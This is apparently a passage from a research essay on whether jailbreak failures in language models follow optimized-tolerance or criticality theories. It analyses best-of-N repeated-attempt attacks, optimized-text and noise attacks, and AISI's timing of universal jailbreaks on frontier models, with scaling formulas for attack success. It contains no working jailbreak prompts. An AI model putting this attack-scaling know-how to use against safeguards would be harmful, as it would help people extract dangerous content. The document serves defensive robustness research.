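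The protection carried over to a weaker attack at every model size. When Howe and colleagues altered the original attack slightly, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they altered it more drastically, no model was reliably protected. This looks like a generalization gap that widens as attacks become less familiar. Under HOT, further training should eventually make the models worse than when they started, but they report no such reversal.

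They also measured how much computing effort an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If D is the effort spent on hardening and A is the effort spent on the attack, the relation was roughly

A ∝ Dˢ

with s below 1 for every model size on the spam task. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who quadrupled the effort spent on hardening would only double the attacker's cost. That favours attackers, but their advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually cost more than defending it.

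### How long commercial models hold out

Commercial developers have hardened their models over many generations, so any reserve that hardening uses up should be running low by now. In-house experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. But Computer Weekly reported that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two models, released six months apart, that differed by a factor of 40 in the effort required for certain kinds of malicious request.

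The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. The hours experts need to jailbreak a model may therefore overstate how well it is protected against someone with such a tool.

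The improvement is very uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's attack team reported that breaking the same model took about five hours for requests related to biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributed the progress to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. Part of that effort went into separate classifiers, so the times reflect the whole system and not only the effects of training.

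A 30-fold difference between subjects resembles a forest with most of its firebreaks in one corner. It would be evidence for HOT only if attacks on the other subjects had taken longer than ten minutes before developers strengthened the protection against biological misuse. We can't tell from the published figures, but AISI could find out by having the same people attack successive versions of a model on a less protected subject, with the same time limit.

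### Frequent small failures and rare large ones

HOT also predicts that suppressing frequent small failures can make rare large ones more likely. No study seems to have shown this for a safety-trained language model. Most of the experiments here measure attack success rates, which ignore severity, so they could not have detected it. A test would need to grade the severity of every harmful answer before and after hardening, with enough attempts to observe the rare severe cases.

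The closest available measure is how much a model's resistance varies between attacks. In the model of the aging immune system, the spread of losses grew from the first infection onwards, whereas in Obidov and colleagues' experiment with plain requests, the spread of rejection rates shrank after hardening. DeepSeek-7B's rejection rates ranged from 38% to 93% across the nine kinds of prompt before hardening, and from 85% to 100% afterwards. The range also narrowed on the other four models. However, the attacks that succeed most often do not necessarily obtain the most dangerous answers, so rejection rates are only a rough equivalent of losses.

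Developers also seem more like Newman and colleagues' risk-averse forester than one who cares only about average yield. They guard against biological misuse much more heavily than misuse in other subjects, tolerating frequent failures with limited consequences to make a rare catastrophe less likely.

The immune model shows how such caution would change the best stopping point. Let J be the expected loss, σ its standard deviation and n the number of infections so far. Suppose the body could stop making memory cells at any time, and a cautious designer wants to minimize

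J + λσ

where λ is positive and measures how much she dislikes variation. At the best stopping point, a further infection would change J by exactly −λ times the change in σ. Because σ always grows with n, J must still be falling at that point. The designer therefore stops before the 250th infection and keeps more naive cells in reserve, even though the average loss could still improve.

For a language model, a comparable objective could give more weight to severe harms, or minimize the failure rate on whichever known attack works best instead of the average over all of them. The second approach protects a model if attackers switch between known attacks, but it gives no guarantee against attacks outside that set. Howe and colleagues came close to this approach by using attacks optimized against the current model in every round of training, but this still did not protect against a drastically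 altered attack. Nasr and colleagues also write that such training gives meaningful robustness only against the kinds of attack used in it.

A developer worried about using up a model's general resistance could keep several types of attack out of training and test each new version on them. If further hardening makes the attacks used in training succeed less often but the withheld ones succeed more often, the model has reached the point where Stromberg and Carlson's simulated body began to age, and the developer can return to the previous version. Whenever the developer trains on one of the withheld types, they have to find another to replace it.

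## What power laws in repeated jailbreak attempts show

Since 2024, several teams have reported power laws in jailbreak experiments that measured how the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once grows with the number of attempts. HOT and SOC both predict power laws in the sizes of failures, which these experiments did not measure, so the results don't by themselves support either theory.

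### Thousands of attempts at the same request

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. An attacker can exploit this by sending many slightly altered copies of a request and keeping any harmful answer. In a 2024 paper, Hughes and colleagues called this best-of-N jailbreaking, where N is the number of attempts. They tried each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests, up to 10,000 times on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

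Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the results for seven of these models. If Aₖ is the attack success rate after k attempts at each request, six of the models came close to the formula

−log Aₖ = a k^(−b)

When the success rate is near 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that the model has refused every time. Under the formula, this share falls as a power of the number of attempts.

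The exponent b ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. According to the fitted formulas, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raises the success rate from 14% to 55% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 69% to 96% on GPT-4o mini.

### How exponentials add up to a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling. If a single attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is

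(1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at a request is independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. The data confirmed this exponential decline for individual requests, so the power law had to come from averaging over requests that differ in difficulty.

Suppose a test contains three requests, with p equal to 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001. The table gives the chance that each is still unbroken.

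| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 99.0% | 99.99% | 78.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 99.0% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 12.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

After 1,000 attempts, the model has certainly complied with the easy request, probably with the middle one, and almost certainly not with the hard one. Each request's chance of still being refused drops quickly once the number of attempts reaches about 1/p, but those points are far apart, so the average across requests declines slowly. It declines in steps with only three requests, but the steps merge into a smooth curve when there are many requests of every difficulty in between.

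To find the shape of that curve, let f(p) be the density of p across requests. The average unbroken share is then

∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp

When k is large, only requests with a very small p contribute, and for them (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−pk). If f(p) is close to C p^(b − 1) near zero, substituting u = pk gives

C ∫ p^(b − 1) e^(−pk) dp = C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b − 1) e^(−u) du

The last integral does not depend on k, so the unbroken share is proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild assumptions. If the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density must behave as p^(b − 1) near zero.

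After k attempts, attackers have broken nearly all requests with p well above 1/k and almost none with p well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k. If b is 0.5, that share is proportional to the square root of 1/k, so 100 times as many attempts leave a tenth as many requests unbroken.

How the average unbroken share falls depends on how p is distributed across requests. If every request had the same p, the average would fall exponentially too. If all values of p between 0 and 1 were equally common, it would be 1/(k + 1), a power law with an exponent of 1. If values above some minimum were equally common and none fell below it, the decline would eventually become exponential.

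Llama 3 8B resembles the last case. It was the only one of the seven models that did not follow a power law, and its share of unbroken requests fell faster than any power of k. The attackers broke each of the 159 requests within 10,000 attempts, so there were no nearly unbreakable requests to slow the decline.

The jailbreak attempts were not fully independent, because Hughes and colleagues sent them in batches of 60 and stopped working on a request after its first success. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a minor correction, but they suspect it explains why their two ways of estimating the exponent agreed less well on jailbreaks than on a mathematics dataset.

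### Mathematics problems behave the same way

The mathematics data came from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems, and the share solved at least once followed the same formula. The exponent rose with model size, from 0.194 at 70 million parameters to 0.370 at 12 billion.

A power law also appears when Pythia repeatedly attempts mathematics problems, which nobody trained it to resist solving. A power law in repeated attempts is therefore not a sign that developers concentrated defences on expected hazards. It appears in Pythia's results because some problems are much harder for the model than others, which is true of almost any test.

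Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the spread of difficulty has the shape that produces a power law. The first is that benchmark designers deliberately choose items that are neither all easy nor all hard. The second is that researchers are more likely to report striking patterns. If the first is correct, the exponent partly reflects how designers chose the test requests.

HOT could still be one source of the spread. A developer who protects a model unevenly will make some requests easier to jailbreak than others, and the result might happen to be a power law. But predicting its exponent from HOT would require a rule connecting how much protection the model has against a request to that request's value of p, and nobody has proposed one for language models.

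Even with such a rule, the exponent would be a poor measure of fragility, because it depends on the requests a model refuses most reliably. Suppose hardening backfires on 5 of 159 requests and raises their p from 0.01 to 0.9. The attacker now breaks them in one or two attempts instead of about a hundred, which is a serious loss of safety. But beyond 1,000 attempts the curve looks the same, since those requests would have been broken by then anyway.

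### The easiest requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite end of the distribution, where a request is most likely to succeed. They wanted to use a small test to predict the worst result a developer should expect from a much larger number of users. They used a model without the usual safeguards to generate 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then estimated how likely each question was to draw harmful content from two Claude models and their base versions.

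Let q(n) be the probability of success that only one question in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. For example, suppose one question in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of success, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-100,000 chance. Then −log₁₀ q(n) falls from 6 to 5 when n increases tenfold. Another tenfold increase multiplies it by 5/6 again, to about 4.17, so one question in 10,000 would have at least about a one-in-15,000 chance.

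Researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast how successful the most successful question among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

This power law also has a general statistical explanation, which Jones and colleagues took from extreme value theory. That theory describes the largest values in big samples and holds for many kinds of distribution. The explanation requires neither an optimized defence nor a critical state. Their method also assumes that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution. HOT's main prediction is about what happens when the distributions differ, so successful forecasts are not evidence for or against HOT.

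### Whether the curve is really a power law

Three accounts from 2026 disagree about the shape of the curve over large numbers of attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero its density behaves as p^(α − 1), so the mixture derivation applies and the unbroken share falls as N^(−α). If Aₙ is the measured success rate after n attempts, their forecast for N attempts is

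1 − (1 − Aₙ)(n/N)^α

If 100 jailbreak attempts all fail for 40% of requests and α is 0.4, 1,000 attempts should all fail for about 16%. A larger α means risk grows faster, although the paper says the opposite in one place.

Tests of the forecast covered three kinds of attack on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and used two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the forecast predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true one, had an error of 12.04 points. That method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, so it underestimates what a persistent attacker can achieve.

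The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than one that adds text written by a trained model. By the 15th attempt, the random attack had overtaken the other, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other attack. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted parameters are specific to a particular set of requests.

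Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack changes the law itself. In their formula, the unbroken share after k attempts is proportional to

k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

This is a power law if μ is zero, but the exponential factor eventually dominates if μ is positive. When μ is 0.001, the exponential factor divides the unbroken share by about 2.7 at 1,000 attempts and by about 22,000 at 10,000. A positive μ means that even the best-protected request has some minimum chance of success on every attempt.

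They explain the minimum with a model borrowed from spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting ways. A spin glass has many stable arrangements, or basins, separated by barriers. Here each basin stands for a group of similar answers, and some basins are unsafe. Without an attack, certain requests lead almost entirely to safe basins. A weak attack pushes the model slightly towards the unsafe basins, and a strong attack pushes it so far that no request remains almost perfectly safe.

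In the experiments, the small model Llama-3.2-3B clearly departed from a power law when attackers added optimized text to the requests. A stronger model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and this explanation of its breakdown. In Biroli's model, an attempt succeeds with probability

p = e^(−α − η/T)

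Here α is the request's own barrier (unrelated to the α of the Beta distribution), η is a second barrier that varies randomly between altered copies of the request, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Each request has an effective barrier E, defined so that the request's average success rate is e^(−E). An effective barrier of 3 corresponds to a success rate of 5% per attempt, and one of 7 to about 0.1%.

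Biroli found that E roughly follows a normal distribution across requests. Such a distribution has very few extreme values, so an attacker runs out of nearly unbreakable requests faster than under a power law. The local exponent, the steepness of the curve at a given number of attempts, should therefore keep rising. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts.

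Biroli compared the barrier model with the Beta distribution and a plain power law, fitting each to at most 100 altered copies per request and predicting the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. The barrier model's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta distribution's by 1.7 on Qwen2.5-3B and 1.9 on Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen2.5-3B, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, which helps explain why the Beta forecast did so well in Feng and colleagues' tests.

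### What causes the sudden drop

Biroli also saw an exponential drop, but attributes it to the limited number of test requests. The same effect appears in the three-request example, where the average declines slowly until only the hardest request is left, then collapses between 100,000 and 1,000,000 attempts because a single request follows an exponential. A fourth request with an even smaller p would postpone the collapse. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 test requests, the larger subsets did depart from the smooth curve later.

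Errors by the judge can produce a similar drop. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of a model's answers to some request as harmful, it will probably report a jailbreak within a few hundred attempts, even if the model never produces a harmful answer. Biroli's main judge, Granite Guardian, made many such errors. In a manual check of answers from Qwen2.5-3B, only 14% of those it had marked as harmful were harmful, compared with 79% for the judge that comes with HarmBench. On the 20 hardest requests, people labelled 97 answers that only Granite had marked as harmful, and found that two were.

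With Granite as the judge, the drop on Qwen2.5-3B began at about 100 attempts. With the HarmBench judge, Biroli's model predicts that it would begin at about 20,000, beyond the end of the experiment. The rise of the exponent above 2 on Qwen2.5-3B is therefore weak evidence about real jailbreaks. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more convincing because its exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.65 at 3,000 with the stricter judge, and no single request dominated the curve in that range.

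Biroli has not shown that Halder and colleagues are wrong. Halder and colleagues saw the exponential drop when they added optimized text to the requests, whereas Biroli studied random changes and says that the barrier model does not cover attacks that improve step by step. A strong attack might well leave no request fully protected. Researchers could test this by repeating the optimized attacks with several times as many requests. If the drop moves to a larger number of attempts, it comes from the size of the test. If it stays at the same number, and a stricter judge does not remove it, Halder and colleagues are probably right about its cause.

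Neither the barrier model nor the spin-glass model is a version of SOC. In a sandpile, each grain changes the pile for the next one, but in these models one attempt has no effect on the next. The landscape is fixed apart from the attacker's influence on it, and nothing drives it towards a critical point. An exponent that keeps rising would also be unexpected at a critical point, where a single power law should hold over a wide range.

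### How safety training changes the spread

Biroli also compares the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had only pretraining, with the instruction-tuned version, which has also learned to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. This comparison bears more directly on HOT. The table converts the barriers into success rates. "Weakly" and "strongly" protected requests have barriers one standard deviation below and above the mean.

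| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mean barrier | 0.72 | 4.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 1.76 |
| Success per attempt, weakly protected request | 67% | 7.1% |
| Success per attempt, typical request | 49% | 1.2% |
| Success per attempt, strongly protected request | 35% | 0.2% |

Training made the model much safer and its protection much more uneven. An attempt at a weakly protected request is about twice as likely to succeed as one at a strongly protected request in the base model, and 34 times as likely in the instruction-tuned model. A HOT forest is uneven in a similar way.

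But HOT requires some requests to lose protection, and these results show little sign of that. When each model's requests are ranked from weakest to strongest protection and compared rank by rank, the fitted curves show the instruction-tuned model as safer everywhere above the weakest 0.5%, where the curves cross. The base model's results come from only 100 requests, too few to estimate protection for the weakest 0.5%. A fair test of HOT would also have to start from a model that already refuses.

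The wider spread may not come from the way training distributes protection, either. Biroli attacked the models by adding random noise to their internal representation of each request. Reducing the noise on Qwen2.5-3B from 0.038 to 0.024 raised the mean barrier from 3.41 to 6.77 and the spread from 0.83 to 1.60. Judging the same answers with HarmBench instead of Granite raised the mean from 3.07 to 6.53 and the spread from 0.55 to 1.16. Almost anything that makes success rarer seems to make requests look more different from one another, because they have little room to differ when half of all attempts succeed.

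The mean does not fully determine the spread. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B have similar mean barriers, 2.75 and 3.03, but their spreads are 1.89 and 0.69. Their developers' different training methods might explain this. However, Biroli set the noise separately for each model so that attacks would succeed at similar rates, and Gemma received about five times as much as Llama. The two Qwen2.5-7B versions received the same amount, so unequal noise does not affect the comparison between them, but the base version gave 800 answers per request and the other gave 30,000.

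Biroli suggests that a wide spread of barriers can help against a very persistent attacker, though it also allows more easy successes. If two models have a mean barrier of 5, one with a spread of 0.5 and the other with a spread of 2, the barrier model predicts that ten attempts per request will break about 7% of requests on the even model and 18% on the uneven one. After 1,000 attempts per request, those figures rise to 99% and 86%. The uneven model's figure is lower because some of its barriers are far above the average.

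That advice treats every request as equally harmful. If the most dangerous requests are among those that succeed after only a few attempts, a developer would be foolish to accept the tradeoff.

### Number of attempts and size of failure

Equal counting also prevents these curves from testing the power laws that HOT and SOC predict. The exponents in those laws describe how much land burns in wildfires and how many grains move in sandpiles. A curve of repeated attempts plots the share of requests against the number of tries, and neither measures damage.

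Two models could have identical curves even if one gave only trivial answers when it failed and the other gave catastrophic ones. The harm from a model's failures could also follow a power law even if every request had the same p, which would make the curve of attempts exponential.

Whichever theory is right, the curves show that developers who test each request only once can badly underestimate the risk from someone with the time and software to make many attempts.

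### Power laws in real conversations

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for power laws in what people write to chatbots. They collected 2.2 million conversations from public chat logs, a website where users shared their exchanges with ChatGPT, and two hacking events. They sampled 103,981 of these and measured the complexity of the text in 12 ways, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary and how well it could be compressed.

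Creo and colleagues sorted the conversations into successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful jailbreaks and normal conversations, which gave 36 combinations of measure and conversation type. None met their criterion for a power law. Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal conversations. The clearest differences were that successful jailbreaks were slightly longer and more repetitive. They conclude that the complexity of jailbreaks has a practical ceiling, perhaps because human ingenuity is limited.

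Simple jailbreaks fit HOT and SOC at least as well as elaborate ones do. Both theories are about the size of the damage, and both allow a small, simple trigger to cause a great deal of it.

The result is also less firm than the size of the dataset suggests. Creo and colleagues used automatic toxicity scores to identify jailbreaks. The user's messages had to be toxic, and for a jailbreak to count as successful, the chatbot's replies had to be toxic too. This method could classify a polite request for help with a weapon as normal and an exchange of insults as a jailbreak.

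Their criterion for a power law is odd too. They accepted one only if statistical tests found no significant difference between its fit and the fits of two alternative curves. In a sample this large, tests detect even trivial differences. As worded, the criterion would also reject a power law that fitted clearly better than both alternatives.

Conversation logs could still provide a better test than repeated attempts, because they record what people ask and how often. Researchers would need to grade the harmful answers by severity for each version of a model. The logs that Creo and colleagues used may already allow a rough version of this test. In the largest set with dates, the average toxicity of the chatbot's replies dropped in June 2023, when OpenAI updated its models, while the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same. But the average does not show whether the worst answers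 became rarer along with the mild ones.

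## Whether language models sit near a critical state

The argument for self-organized criticality (SOC) starts from how a signal passes through the dozens of layers in a deep network. If every layer weakens the signal, the output hardly depends on the input, and if every layer strengthens it, small differences in the input grow until they dominate the output. Networks learn best near the balance between the two. Developers keep the designs that learn well, so their choices could bring networks close to a critical point without anyone intending it.

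If small changes in a prompt can set off large cascades, whether or not developers anticipated those changes, that would help explain why expert testers keep finding jailbreaks in models that different companies trained in different ways.

### What a claim of criticality requires

Since so many processes produce power laws, physicists ask for more than a straight line on a log-log plot.

Disturbances must arrive slowly, as grains do in the sandpile, so that each avalanche has a single cause and a clear beginning and end. In a network, researchers usually count a unit as active when its signal exceeds a threshold. An avalanche is then an unbroken run of activity. Its size is the total activity, and its duration is the number of steps or layers it lasts.

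The branching ratio, m, is the average number of further units that each active unit sets off. Starting from one active unit, the average total is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

This gives 2 units if m is 0.5, 10 if m is 0.9 and 100 if m is 0.99. When m is below 1, the system is subcritical and activity dies out. At m = 1 the system is critical and the average has no limit. Above 1 it is supercritical and activity can keep growing. In simple branching models, avalanche sizes follow a power law only up to about 2/(1 − m)², which is 200 units when m is 0.9. A researcher who saw only avalanches smaller than this could find a nearly straight line on a log-log plot even though the system is not critical.

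The exponents must also fit together. Suppose the frequency of avalanches falls with size S as S^(−τ) and with duration D as D^(−α), and the average size of an avalanche of duration D grows as D^γ. The avalanches that last longer than D are then roughly the ones larger than D^γ. The share lasting longer than D falls as D^(−(α − 1)), and the share larger than D^γ falls as D^(−γ(τ − 1)). The two shares must be equal, so

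γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1)

Researchers can measure all three exponents separately and check whether they satisfy the relation. However, the derivation does not assume a critical point, so a system could satisfy it without being critical.

Two further tests help show whether a system is critical. Avalanches of different durations should have the same average shape after rescaling. The power law should also extend to larger avalanches in a larger system, because at a critical point only the system's size limits how large avalanches can get. To show that a critical system is also self-organized, researchers have to push it away from the critical point and see it return without outside adjustment.

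### Avalanches in deep networks

Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues applied most of these tests in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025). They built randomly weighted networks of 3,000 layers with 25 to 1,000 units per layer, fed in weak random signals and collected about 4 million avalanches. An avalanche lasted as long as the signal stayed stronger than it was when it entered the network.

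For very wide networks, the estimated exponents were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. These are close to the values for Barkhausen noise, the crackle produced when regions of a magnet flip in bursts. In the widest networks tested, the relation between exponents predicted a γ of 1.59, compared with 1.53 from a direct fit and 1.58 from rescaling the avalanche shapes.

This is good evidence of a critical point, but the networks were untrained, and Ghavasieh and colleagues had set them up to be at that point. They set every bias (a constant added to a unit's input) to zero and, for each width, chose the spread of weights that made the log-log plots straightest. The lines are therefore straight partly because of that choice, and the agreement between exponents is better evidence.

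In a separate experiment with 400-layer networks, those that learned to recognize handwritten digits had started in a region where the signal was especially sensitive to changes in the weights. A true critical point existed only when the biases were zero. With nonzero biases, there was a region of high but limited sensitivity, which shrank as the biases grew and eventually disappeared.

Strong inputs also move a network away from a critical point, and real inputs usually activate much of the first layer at once. Ghavasieh and colleagues conclude that deep networks are at best "quasi-critical". The same objection applies to language models. A model finishes processing one token before it generates the next, but each token sends activity through every layer, so the network has no quiet state in which an avalanche could start.

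Three ResNets, image networks with shortcuts between layers like those in most language models, showed weaker power laws, although the exponents were still roughly consistent with one another. These networks were also untrained.

### What brings a network to the critical point

Trained networks show a similar closeness to criticality. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, compared 80 trained image classifiers, some of them transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They measured how much a tiny change in the input could grow on its way through the network. If it can grow at most by a factor Λ over L layers, the Lyapunov exponent is

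λ = (1/L) log Λ

At the critical point λ is zero. If λ is 0.1, a change can grow about 150-fold over 50 layers.

All 80 networks were supercritical, but those closer to the critical point were more accurate, and newer networks tended to be closer. Measures of closeness to criticality explained 32% to 50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7% to 20% for measures of network size. Newer networks differ from older ones in many other ways, so a training experiment on handwritten digits is more informative. In it, Vock and Meisel penalized deviations from a chosen value of λ, and accuracy was highest when that value was zero.

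If anything, this is evidence against the idea that criticality makes networks fragile. A supercritical network amplifies small changes more than a critical one does, so moving it down to the critical point should make it less sensitive to them. Vock and Meisel report more robust results from their penalty, but they mean that accuracy depended less on the network's starting weights, which is little evidence about how well the network resists attacks.

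How a network gets near the critical point also matters. In a later paper, *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) added a rule that adjusts each unit using only its own activity. The rule strengthens some of a unit's incoming connections if the unit responds weakly to differences between inputs, and weakens them if it responds strongly. All the networks settled at a branching ratio of 1, whether they began with connections so weak that signals vanished or so strong that signals exploded. This is real self-organization, because the networks reached the critical point from both sides without anyone measuring their distance from it.

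Ordinary training has no such rule. When Vock and Meisel trained networks by gradient descent alone, the networks drifted into the supercritical range instead of settling near the critical point. Adding the rule kept them near that point but lowered their accuracy. The rule and gradient descent changed the weights in largely unrelated, slightly opposed directions, though a better rule might avoid the loss of accuracy.

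The two papers are compatible if gradient descent pushes a network away from the critical point while researchers choose architectures and training recipes that keep it closer. Selecting designs for performance is optimization, which is the starting point of highly optimized tolerance (HOT) rather than self-organized criticality (SOC). *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026) draws a similar distinction in a theoretical model of an AI system's operating loop. Cascades without a typical size occur in one corner of the model's range of settings, but the system does not move there on its own.

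A network that people tuned to a critical point would still be sensitive to small changes, so the failure of self-organization does not settle whether language models sit near a critical state.

### Claims about language models

The boldest claim is the title of a paper by Gokden (2026), *PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality*. PLDR-LLMs are language models with an unusual attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens. Gokden trained versions with 110 million parameters, varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, and the time taken to raise that rate to its maximum. Some settings produced models that wrote readable text and averaged 41% to 43% across six multiple-choice tests. Others produced models that wrote random words and averaged about 35%. Gokden calls the first group near-critical and the second subcritical.

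The main evidence is a quantity Gokden calls an order parameter, which measures how much certain tables inside the attention mechanism change when the model generates text again from the same prompts. For the final table, it was at most about 0.02 in the near-critical models and at least 16 in the two main subcritical ones.

This is odd evidence for criticality, because a critical system should be unusually sensitive to disturbances and these tables barely changed. Gokden also selected the learning rates and warm-up periods by hand, so the models did not self-organize.

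There may be a simpler explanation. In Gokden's equations, the tables depend on a sum over all the tokens in a passage, which during training would include tokens the model has yet to predict. A model could then reduce its training error by using information about those tokens, which it wouldn't have when writing new text. This would explain why the subcritical models had lower training error than the near-critical ones but wrote gibberish. It would also explain why the better models were those whose tables stayed fixed, since a fixed table can't carry information about a passage's later tokens.

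Wang and Du (2026) make a much more cautious claim in *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*. They studied two families of ordinary language models, Pico-LM and Pythia, with 11 million to 570 million parameters. For Pico-LM they took snapshots of the gradient, which has one number for each weight. For Pythia they used the differences between saved versions of the model.

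They placed these numbers on the nodes of an artificial network and let the largest tenth spill over to neighbouring nodes, repeating this until no number exceeded the original threshold. The size of the cascade grew as N to the power 0.988 for Pico-LM and 0.996 for Pythia, where N is the number of values in the snapshot.

Random numbers give an exponent of 1, so these results provide almost no evidence of criticality. A tenth of the nodes are active at the start by design, which already makes cascade size roughly proportional to N. Cascade duration does differ from the random case, with an exponent of about 0.05 for random numbers, 0.22 for Pico-LM and −0.04 for Pythia. Something in training therefore affects how the cascades unfold, but in opposite directions in the two families, or at least in the two kinds of snapshot. Wang and Du explicitly do not claim that language-model training is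 a case of SOC.

In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) applied the same kind of probe to grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, generalizes to new ones. Wang trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. The cascade exponent was 1.12 before the networks generalized and 0.92 afterwards. It stayed above 1 in networks that never generalized.

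Wang interprets the crossing at 1 as a critical transition. Based on the comparison with networks that never generalized, the probe probably detects something about learning. But the network passes through the supposed critical value, whereas a sandpile stays near its critical point. In a second task, the exponent crossed 1 in the other direction. The network trains on all four possible inputs in that task, so it cannot show generalization. In both papers the cascades take place on the artificial network, not in the language model itself.

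### Power laws without a critical point

*Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ren and Feng, 2026) comes closer to measuring a trained network's own avalanches. Recurrent networks read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Ren and Feng trained networks with 8 to 128 memory units to judge whether film reviews were positive, using 28 random seeds for each size. They then recorded activity as the networks read 15,000 new reviews.

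In the smallest networks, the branching ratio rose to nearly 0.9 during training, and avalanche sizes followed a power law up to a cutoff. The larger networks had lower ratios and stayed subcritical. If this trend continued, modern language models would be far from critical, but they have a different architecture and are much larger, so the extrapolation is weak. Even in the smallest networks, the power-law exponent changed substantially with the threshold for counting a unit as active.

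Ren and Feng also show how a power law could arise without a critical network. They suppose that each review produces its own branching ratio, always below 1. Activity on any one review then fades exponentially, but the average over many reviews fades much more slowly and can follow a power law. Power laws in repeated jailbreak attempts arise in a similar way, because requests differ in difficulty.

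The structure of language can have the same effect. Words in a sentence depend on each other through phrases and clauses, which form a tree. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) generated text from artificial grammars with this structure at different temperatures, or levels of randomness. They measured how strongly tokens depend on each other at different distances. This dependence followed a power law in distance at every temperature they tested, with no sign of a critical temperature, although at high temperatures they had as few as three points to fit.

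They explain the result with a simplified language of two symbols. Suppose each step along the tree multiplies the correlation between symbols by q, which is less than 1. Two tokens that are r positions apart in the text are only about 2 log₂ r steps apart on the tree, so their correlation is

q^(2 log₂ r) = r^(2 log₂ q)

The correlation falls exponentially with distance along the tree but as a power law with distance along the text. If q is 0.8, the correlation is multiplied by 0.64 each time the distance along the text doubles. A different q changes the exponent, but the decay along the text is still a power law.

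Real language models might still have a critical temperature. Kühn and Rosenow cite work by Nakaishi and colleagues, who reported signs of one in text from GPT-2 and Pythia. The models repeated themselves below that temperature and became incoherent above it. Kühn and Rosenow did not test trained models, so their result does not refute this. But a developer or user sets the temperature, so criticality at only one setting would not be self-organized. For refusal, Biroli could predict attack success at temperatures other than the one used to fit the barrier model, which would be difficult if there were a sharp transition between those temperatures.

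### From criticality to refusal

No study appears to have linked a measure of criticality to refusals or jailbreaks. Existing studies measure signals, gradients or the statistics of text. A network could be near a critical point and still refuse reliably if its refusals had a wide margin. For example, a change in a prompt might affect thousands of units but reduce the refusal signal by only a tenth of the amount needed to produce a harmful answer. A subcritical network could also fail if a request never activated its refusal signal.

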